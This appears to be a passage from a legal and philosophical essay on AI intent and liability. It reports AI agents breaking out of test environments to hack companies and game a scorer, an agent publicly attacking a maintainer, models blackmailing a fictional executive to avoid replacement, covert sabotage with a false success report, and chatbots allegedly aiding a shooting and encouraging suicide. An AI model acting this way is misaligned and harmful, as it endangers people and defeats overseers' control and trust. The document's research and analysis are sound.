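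Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person must also be aware of the risk. Mythos 5 wrote down the relevant risk before it acted, so it comes closer to the Code's definition than a system that never represented the danger.

Meta's case is harder to classify. Irregular had also been testing one of Meta's models and had accidentally given it internet access, as Meta confirmed in August 2026. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model exploited a weakness in an outside service. It also cites a report by The Information that the model altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular said the cause was the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.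 The model may likewise have broken in to complete its exercise, but without a record of its reasoning or any reruns, this is a guess.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. The agent's task was to contribute code to scientific software, and it ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model tools and broad permissions to act on its own. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI and speculating about his motives.

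*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, the agent damaged his reputation as a means of changing his mind. If it was retaliating instead, this would be the only case here in which a machine harmed someone for the sake of harming them. A third possibility is that the agent was imitating angry posts in its training text by programmers whose code had been rejected, with no further aim. Researchers could test the coercion explanation by restarting the agent at the moment of rejection and telling it that nobody can reverse the decision. If it still published the post, coercion would be an unlikely motive.

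The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that they did not read the post before it appeared. But the agent's standing instructions told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right, which makes a hostile response to rejection less surprising. The instructions do not mention Shambaugh or suggest a personal attack, so if the account is accurate, the operator encouraged the agent to be combative, and the agent chose whom to attack and how. But the operator has an obvious reason to play down their own part. If they requested the post, the agent was much closer to a tool.

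### Blackmail in a fictional company

The clearest example of harm as a means comes from a laboratory. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of sixteen models from several developers. In its best-known experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industry. The emails it read showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that this executive was having an affair.

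Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. When the models faced both replacement and a conflict with their assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The executive was fictional, so nobody was harmed. Within the story, the models appeared to be trying to stay in operation or keep pursuing their assigned goal, and they used fear as the means. Blackmail depends on the target's fear, so that fear can't be a side effect.

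Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had placed the affair and the deadline close together in a short series of emails and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. A model trained on fiction might well infer that the secret was there to be used. The researchers acknowledged this problem and tried to measure part of it. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only doing what the researchers seemed to want. But what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, as Mythos 5 later illustrated. The percentages also don't show how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use, where an agent seldom has both a motive for blackmail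 and a secret to use.

Anthropic has reported that newer models do substantially better on the original blackmail tests. But progress on a published test may not carry over to new situations, and Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in other simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model ran experiments for an AI laboratory and had raised ethical objections to the next experiment. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, then reported a successful run. It had written beforehand that cancelling the job would alert the staff and that the key was to "intervene subtly". It admitted this only when the fictional project leader asked directly.

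Here ruining the experiment was the immediate aim, and deceiving the staff was a means of keeping them from restarting it. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 sabotaged it covertly once. The ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered and told the staff. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more often than any other model that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs.

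The objection about contrived scenarios also applies here. Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they caution against using the results to rank models. Such experiments are more useful for showing that a model can carry out a plan that uses harm or deception as a means. Nobody staged the real break-ins to provoke misconduct, so they are better evidence that agents sometimes carry out such plans outside contrived scenarios.

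### Rogue AI or human carelessness?

The most popular description of the Hugging Face incident comes from Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks security threats, found little new in the incident apart from the attacker's speed and autonomy. It considered the lasting lessons ordinary, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code.

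There is plenty of evidence that the people responsible for these systems were careless. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards and monitoring it used elsewhere, and many of the exercises had no legitimate solution. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic had not checked that its exercises were sealed off, and its prompts did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The operator of MJ Rathbun let an agent publish posts about real people without reading them.

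Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "rogue" in the sense that they knowingly went beyond what people had authorised. There is much weaker evidence that they were rogue in the sense of having turned against their makers to pursue their own ends. They were mostly trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, although some had begun to collect access and credentials for the group's general use.

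Evidence that poor precautions allowed the harm doesn't show that the model's actions were unintentional. Experiments after the incidents suggest that both the setting and the model made a difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic kept the setting the same and changed the model. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better precautions would probably have prevented the harm, but a different model might also have avoided it under the same poor precautions.

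Human carelessness may also help explain why a model behaves this way. OpenAI found that attempts at elaborate cheating were rewarded and became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating, and the resulting model would break out of a simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. But not every failure has a known origin in training. Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

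A flawed upbringing can help explain why someone does harm without making the harm an accident. If parents reward a child for stealing, they are partly responsible for the thefts, but the child still steals on purpose. Similarly, OpenAI's mistakes help explain why hundreds of agents were willing and able to attack Hugging Face. The agents' plan to fool the scorer explains why they attacked that company in particular and what they looked for once inside.

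## Whose intent counts when a chatbot's words precede a death?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the damage themselves. A chatbot that only writes text can hurt someone only through a person who reads it, and that person has their own intentions. The intent could therefore belong to the chatbot, the company that runs it or the user. This doesn't settle who is responsible, because people are sometimes guilty of crimes to which they contributed only words.

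### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and injured six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. According to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, prosecutors plan to seek the death penalty and the trial should start on 8 June 2027.

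In a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Florida alleges that Ikner planned the attack with help from the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. According to the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Ikner asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and ChatGPT answered that a shooting with fewer victims could still get national coverage if it happened at an elementary school or a major college. ChatGPT also allegedly told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate the handgun. No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint quotes only short extracts, though Chabba's family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages.

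James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He said, "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. The investigation has led to no reported charges against the company.

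OpenAI denies responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal (quoted in Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the questions were ambiguous, since a student afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one. This is a good defence of any single answer, but a weaker one if the same user asked about notoriety, crowds and a handgun. However, the state selected those questions from a long record after learning what had happened.

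### What a helper has to intend

The state's possible basis for a murder charge is *aiding and abetting*, the rule that someone who helps with a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors broadly have to prove three things:

1. Somebody committed the crime or attempted it.
2. The helper did or said something that assisted or encouraged that person.
3. The helper intended the crime to happen.

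Words can be enough for the second step. Someone who tells a burglar when the owners will be away has helped with the burglary without going near the house. For the third step, Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The *Model Penal Code* similarly requires that the helper act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence.

Without the third step, the rule would cover too many people. A shop assistant who sells a kitchen knife and a librarian who finds a map of the campus may both help a murderer, and neither has done anything wrong. The difficult case is a dealer who sells a gun to a customer who has just said he is going to kill his wife. The dealer knows what the gun is for but may not care whether the killing happens, as long as the customer pays. American courts have disagreed about such helpers. Some have treated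 knowing help with a serious crime as enough, or as good evidence of purpose. New York has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for people who believe they are probably helping with a crime.

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the third step. Someone who gave Ikner the same answers because they wanted the shooting to happen could be guilty of murder. If they had realised what he was planning and didn't care, they would be in much the same position as the gun dealer. If they had answered his questions without realising what he was planning, they would probably have committed no crime. Anyone who imagines "a person" in ChatGPT's place has to decide what that person knew and wanted, which is the point in dispute.

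### The chatbot, the company and the user

There is little sign that ChatGPT was trying to bring about the shooting. It probably did not intend the deaths by the test of guaranteeing the outcome, since it would presumably have explained how the handgun worked whether or not a shooting was going to follow. If it had any goal, it was to give a satisfactory answer, and the deaths were at most a side effect.

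Investigators could check this if OpenAI still has the same version of the model and whatever it had stored about Ikner. They could restart it at various points in the conversation and add, for example, that he had sold the gun. They could also ask a copy what this user was probably planning. A correct guess would show that the conversation contained enough to work it out, though not that the original had done so. Even if they proved that ChatGPT foresaw the shooting, it would be in the gun dealer's position, not that of someone who wanted the victims dead. Florida can't charge ChatGPT anyway, because ChatGPT is not a legal person.

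OpenAI is a legal person, and a court could attribute its employees' knowledge to it. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, prosecutors would need to show that the developer intended ChatGPT to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted students to be shot. The law professors consulted for an AFP report carried by NDTV (2026) thought the most plausible charges were negligence or recklessness, which are often misdemeanours. One of them, Matthew Tokson, said a clearer case would probably involve internal documents in which the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. The subpoena seems designed to find such documents.

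Much depends on how specific the company's knowledge was. OpenAI surely knows that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will plan violence, much as a phone company does. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that such general awareness did not make social media companies accomplices in an Islamic State attack. A chatbot gives one user much more tailored help than a platform that hosts other people's posts. But OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned, as Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its computers held his messages, but an employee may not have read them, and if none did, there may be no knowledge to attribute to the company.

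A Canadian case offers stronger evidence that a company knew of the danger. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account, and the company had banned it months earlier for possible violent use, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026). Altman apologised for not telling the police, and seven families have sued. If the staff recognised a serious danger and did nothing more about it, that might be negligence or even recklessness, but it would still be far from wanting the attack to succeed.

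If a jury convicts Ikner, the user, of first-degree premeditated murder, it will have found that he meant to kill. That finding would be only the first step in a case against anyone who helped him, because the law can hold a helper responsible for the killer's *act* only if the helper had an intent of their own. Help from a chatbot does not weaken the killer's intent, but Ikner's lawyers have still asked for the state's evidence about OpenAI, including anything relevant to guilt or penalty. Evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him might matter to jurors deciding whether he should be executed.

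### When the user dies

Aiding and abetting requires a crime, and suicide is not a crime in the United States. Many states make it a separate offence to assist or encourage suicide. A person can also be guilty of manslaughter without wanting anyone to die. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because, at seventeen, she had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, even when he hesitated. Prosecutors had to prove that her conduct was wanton or reckless, not that she intended his death. The claim that "a person would have been charged" is therefore easier to defend in some suicide cases than in the Florida shooting.

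The best-known civil suit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* quotes the chat logs. When Sewell wrote that he did not know whether his plan would work, the chatbot told him not to talk that way, then said his doubt was not a good reason "to not go through with it". The first remark could be an attempt to stop him, but the second reads like encouragement. A model continuing a dramatic dialogue could have produced both without pursuing any outcome for the boy.

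In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including wrongful death and defective design. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In July she denied the defendants permission for an immediate appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

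In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and offered to write a note. Florida's complaint repeats one of their allegations. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something where his family would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly told him not to and suggested that its conversation with him be "the first place where someone actually sees you". OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and says that it directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Both accounts could be accurate, because the conversations went on for months.

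This reply is harder to explain than the answers Ikner allegedly received, because it discouraged something that might have saved Adam's life. If a person had written it, it would look like an attempt to make sure he died. But it also encouraged him to keep confiding in ChatGPT, and Florida alleges that OpenAI designed the product to agree with users and prolong their conversations. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by giving copies of the model the same conversation with a different last message, in which Adam says he has decided to live and will tell his mother everything. If the copies supported him, the original was probably going along with his mood. If they advised him to confide only in ChatGPT, prolonging the conversation would be the better explanation. The original would start to look as if it had aimed at his death only if the copies tried to change his mind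 about living.

Other suits make similar allegations about murder. The family of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the murder. According to Florida's complaint, ChatGPT had told him he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband and get away with it. If so, ChatGPT's output referred directly to the murder, and OpenAI could hardly describe it as ambiguous factual questions and answers. NDTV reported that, as of May 2026, no such suit against an AI company had produced a judgment.

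### Why the lawsuits are about design

Florida alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting or for intending to hurt anyone. The counts concern unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Chabba's family also claims gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn, among other things.

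The main advantage of a design claim is that nobody has to prove what OpenAI or ChatGPT intended. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. It objects to features such as ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users, its imitation of human emotion and its suggestions of further topics. OpenAI presumably chose at least some of these on purpose. The claim therefore combines an intentional design with a foreseeable death, which is much easier to prove than that anyone intended the death. There may also be a financial reason to avoid alleging intent, since liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured party intended.

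Mental states still matter in parts of the case. In its gross negligence claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger, and that Altman pushed for the release of GPT-4o, an earlier model, without sufficient safety review. Florida also wants penalties for "willful" violations of its consumer law, but that law counts a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, even if it did not know.

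Design claims also face difficulties. OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court agrees, product liability rules might not apply. Claimants also have to prove that the design contributed to the death, even though a human decided to pull the trigger. This could be hard for Ikner's factual questions, since he might have found the same answers with a search engine. It should be easier where a chatbot allegedly supported a delusion for months, because a web page doesn't respond to what its reader says.

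These arguments are still before the courts. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the amended suits from victims of the Florida shooting. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the state's separate suit to a Florida court in September, and that Uthmeier then asked for an order barring OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

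### Free speech and the "Hit Man" manual

AI companies also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their chatbots write. They say people have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. They also say that companies afraid of being sued might withhold lawful information from everyone, including people who want to understand school shootings in order to prevent them.

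Character Technologies raised this defence when it tried to have *Garcia* dismissed. Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) described this as a rejection "at least for now". The free speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal on the question, but the case settled without resolving it. In the Florida litigation, Chabba's widow has argued that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

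Some of the doubt about whether a chatbot's output is speech concerns intent. People usually speak to express something, and it is unclear whether a language model does. OpenAI's employees have things to express, but they did not choose the words that Ikner read. The company could claim the words as its own expression, but that would make it harder to argue that they were the unforeseen output of a general-purpose tool.

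Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment's protection has limits. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. That rule protects general arguments for violence, but it fits detailed instructions less well.

The leading case on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin*. In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband, who wanted the boy's money, had hired him. Perry had never killed anyone before, and he followed at least twenty instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, according to McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill*. The victims' families sued the book's publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders. In 1997 a federal appeals court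 held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and Paladin later settled.

The families had an unusual advantage because Paladin had conceded, solely to get an early ruling on free speech, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. The court added that a jury could have inferred this intent without the concession, partly from how Paladin wrote and marketed the book. It also indicated that a publisher should not be liable merely because it could foresee that some reader would misuse what it published.

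OpenAI has made no such concession, and because ChatGPT also writes recipes and computer code, few people would infer from it that OpenAI wants murders to happen. The comparison therefore favours OpenAI on intent, but it is less favourable on knowledge of the reader. Paladin knew every word of its book but had never heard of Perry. ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner after processing what he had written, although perhaps no human at OpenAI had seen his questions or its replies. *Rice* does not settle what should happen when the machine holds information about the reader that no human has seen.

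### A crime without a helper's intent?

In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law under which the helper's intent might not matter. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would apply to companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that "participates in a crime". It would target those with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Lawmakers can't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

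Uthmeier announced the bill before anyone had drafted it, so it is unclear what mental state it would require, though WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* quotes him asking of executives' role in chatbot behaviour, "What intentionality was there?" If the bill requires knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors will need much the same internal documents they are already looking for. If it requires only control, OpenAI would be like a tiger's keeper, who is liable however carefully he locked the cage. But the keeper only has to pay compensation, whereas OpenAI would have a criminal conviction. "Participates" could also cover anything from a personalised murder plan to a correct answer about opening hours.

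## Does it make sense to blame or punish a machine?

Florida cannot charge ChatGPT with a crime, but in experiments, people readily say that a robot knew what it was doing and deserves blame. Some legal scholars think that courts should be able to convict an AI system, though it is less clear what punishing one would achieve.

### How people judge machines

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a man, a woman, a dog, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. Each of the 2,399 completed surveys covered a single question, such as which character was better able to feel pain. The answers about mental capacities fell along two scales, which the researchers called Experience and Agency. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, fear and pleasure,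 while Agency covers those such as planning, self-control and morality.

In some surveys, people instead judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed, with 0.85 for Experience and 0.26 for Agency. According to Theriault and Young (2014), people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear, and a baby the other way round. People might therefore consider a robot suitable for punishment and not much mind hurting it. But they were only comparing characters, so someone who ranked the robot above the frog may have thought that neither deserved punishment. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also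 cites a 2022 study by Tzelios and colleagues that found evidence of only one scale rather than two.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested blame more directly. Each of their 513 American participants read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many local people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

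Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than any other factor. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. Participants thought the act was wrong only if Jarvis knew, whether he was a man, a company or a robot. They were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as to say it of the employee. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to use the word loosely for the robot, so they offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but participants showed no special preference for it when Jarvis was a robot.

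When people fell ill, participants did blame the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed a robot whose pollution had hurt nobody. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. The comparison between the two robots is weak evidence, though, because the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot was described as knowing about the pollution, and not significant when it was described as not knowing.

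Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, reached a rather different conclusion. They gave dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, telling some that a person had acted and others that a machine had. For most of the scenarios, participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong the act was. The researchers then used more than 27,000 responses to estimate how harm and intention affect wrongness, with each measured from 0 to 1:

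wrongness = constant + *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

For machines, *a* was 0.345 and *c* was 0.303. For humans, *a* was 0.182 and *c* was 0.513. The value of *b* was almost the same for both. So if an act seemed completely unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm made it seem about 0.35 more wrong for a machine and 0.18 for a human. If it seemed fully intentional, the increases were about 0.65 and 0.70. Intention therefore made much more difference to how people judged a harmful act by a human. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They admit this is a simplification, since intention also made a machine's harmful acts look worse.

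When a falling tree or a pedestrian jumping into the road caused a car crash, participants attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver. They seemed to see the driver's crash as bad luck and the machine's as an error. But they judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair hiring or school admissions.

This is hard to reconcile with Stuart and Kneer's results, in which a robot's knowledge mattered a great deal and a worse outcome did not increase the blame. The methods may explain part of the difference. Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues asked participants to estimate the machine's intentions. They then put those estimates into the formula, although the estimates depended on whether the story was about a human or a machine. Both experiments also used written stories about imaginary machines, and people might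 judge a chatbot they have confided in for months differently.

These experiments are evidence only about how people judge robots. Stuart and Kneer's participants agreed that the robot knew about the pollution because the story said so. People's judgments also depend on things that have nothing to do with guilt. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes studies in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or looked less human. A robot's appearance would not affect its guilt if guilt depended on what it knew and intended.

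Some theorists argue that criminal law loses public respect if it ignores ordinary views about who is to blame. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take this argument seriously but point out that a punishment can be both popular and unjust. Hanging the Falaise sow may have satisfied the town, but that doesn't show the sow was guilty.

### Could a court convict an AI system?

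In 2015, Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper. For an art project, its creator had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace, and its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to provoke public debate. Abbott and Sarch ask what should happen if a program designed to buy necessities for student rooms learned to buy Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

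Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor also discussed the Random Darknet Shopper, in a 2020 article on whether an AI system can meet the requirements of criminal liability. They distinguished three requirements: the prohibited act, the mental state that goes with it, and the mental capacities that a responsible person needs. A tiger that kills a villager arguably meets the first two but not the third.

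The best-known proposal for convicting machines comes from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. In 2010, he described three ways in which criminal law could deal with a harmful act by an AI system:

- A person deliberately uses the system to commit a crime, much as an adult might get a five-year-old to deliver drugs. The person is guilty, and the system is an "innocent agent".
- A programmer or user does not intend the crime but should have foreseen it. That person is guilty of an offence for which negligence is enough.
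- The system itself meets every requirement of an offence, including the mental one, and is guilty in its own right.

Hallevy called the rule for foreseeable crimes the "natural-probable-consequence" model. Abbott and Sarch find the name odd, because that doctrine normally applies when someone intentionally helps with one crime, such as a theft, and the thief goes on to commit another. Ashton points out that a person can be an accessory only to somebody else's crime, and since an AI system can't commit crimes at present, nobody can be its accessory.

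Convicting the system itself is more controversial. Hallevy argues that nothing should prevent a conviction if the system meets all the requirements, and that courts already convict companies this way. But a young child who takes a toy on purpose may meet every requirement for theft, and the law still excuses the child as too young to be responsible. The comparison with companies also fails when no human has a mental state that a court could attribute to the machine. Another legal scholar, Ying Hu, would convict only robots that can make significant moral decisions, communicate those decisions to humans and act without immediate supervision. These conditions would exclude most simple machines, but a robot could meet all three without understanding why anyone's safety matters.

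Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable human is criminally to blame. In one of their examples, two skilled programmers write separate parts of the software for a self-driving car. The parts interact in a way neither could have foreseen, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts.

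They think a court could find such a system guilty without deciding whether it has a mind. They favour a theory of criminal law in which conduct is culpable if it shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company shows too little regard if it learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system could do the same if it could take account of people's safety and the law but acted as though they mattered little.

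The court could borrow from Bratman to decide whether the system acted purposely, asking whether the system watched for ways to make the harm more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. The court could decide whether the system acted knowingly by asking whether the system would say that the harm was practically certain and would change its plans if told that it wasn't. A similar test might show that the factory agent was reckless, if it had information that workers often reached into the press.

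Legislators could instead create crimes for AI systems that require no mental state. The usual objection is that such crimes condemn the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch think this matters less for a machine that has no feelings. Criminal law also requires a voluntary act, which normally means a movement guided by conscious thought. Legislators would have to change that rule or define the crime as a failure to avoid harm.

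Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI makes sense in theory, but that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. It would require radical changes to the law, could hurt innocent owners and users, and might encourage people to think that machines should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly along with broader civil liability. In 2019 they saw no evidence that hard AI crimes were common, and they accepted that better technology might change how the benefits and drawbacks compare. The break-ins of 2026 make the problem less hypothetical, but putting a model on trial would still have the same drawbacks.

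### Testing the purposes of punishment

People usually justify punishment by one or more of five purposes. They apply very differently to a person, a tiger, a company and an AI model:

| Purpose | Person | Tiger | Company | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Applies to responsible adults | Does not apply | Disputed | Doubtful, and unclear which copy would deserve it |
| Deterrence | Can discourage the offender and others | Can make keepers more careful | Works through managers and owners | Works through developers, but threats may make the model behave worse |
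| Incapacitation | Prison | A cage or death | Dissolution | Shutdown, if nobody else has a copy |
| Reform | Possible, but the person can resist | Barely possible | New managers and procedures | Retraining, which developers can test |
| Public condemnation | Offender, victims and public can understand it | Only people can understand it | Its staff can understand it | People can understand it, but perhaps not the model |

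*Desert* means that wrongdoers should get what they deserve, even if no other good comes of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, so deleting a model that feels nothing may not count as punishment. Abbott and Sarch reply that the one being punished need not find the consequences unpleasant, as long as people normally do. Sending the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik to prison was still punishment, even though he wanted to go there.

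They also consider whether a machine could have interests that punishment would damage. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that some things are good or bad for a plant because of how it lives and grows, and one could say something similar about a program that has functions to perform. Joel Feinberg thought that interests require desires and aims, which plants lack. Foot's view might justify using the word "punishment" for a machine, but it gives little support to the idea that a machine could deserve punishment, because someone who believes that a murderer deserves to suffer is not thinking of the kind of harm that drought does to a tree.

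If AI systems could suffer, punishing them would make more sense, but it would also be easier to treat them unjustly. Abbott and Sarch say the limits on undeserved punishment would then matter, just as it would be unfair to make animals suffer to deter people.

Copying creates a further problem. Suppose a developer saves a copy of a model the day before an agent built on that model breaks into a company. The copy has the same tendencies as the original but has done nothing. Deleting the copy may be a sensible precaution, but it can't deserve deletion for something that happened after the developer saved it. The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar problem because a few agents refused to take part. If they ran on the same model as the attackers, deleting that model would treat the agents that refused the same as those that attacked.

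The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that *deterrence* works only on those who can see that their own choices resemble the ones that got someone else punished. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch thought AI systems probably would not respond to punishment. Today's language models can respond to a threat, but not always by behaving better. In an Anthropic experiment set in a fictional company, many models blackmailed the executive who planned to replace them. A model that expected to be deleted for breaking the law might try to hide what it had done.

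Abbott and Sarch therefore hope to deter people. The developers and owners of a valuable AI system would have a financial reason to prevent crimes if a court could order its destruction, which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey call the "robot death penalty". But a large fine or an order to pay damages would give them much the same reason, without a trial about what the machine knew or intended.

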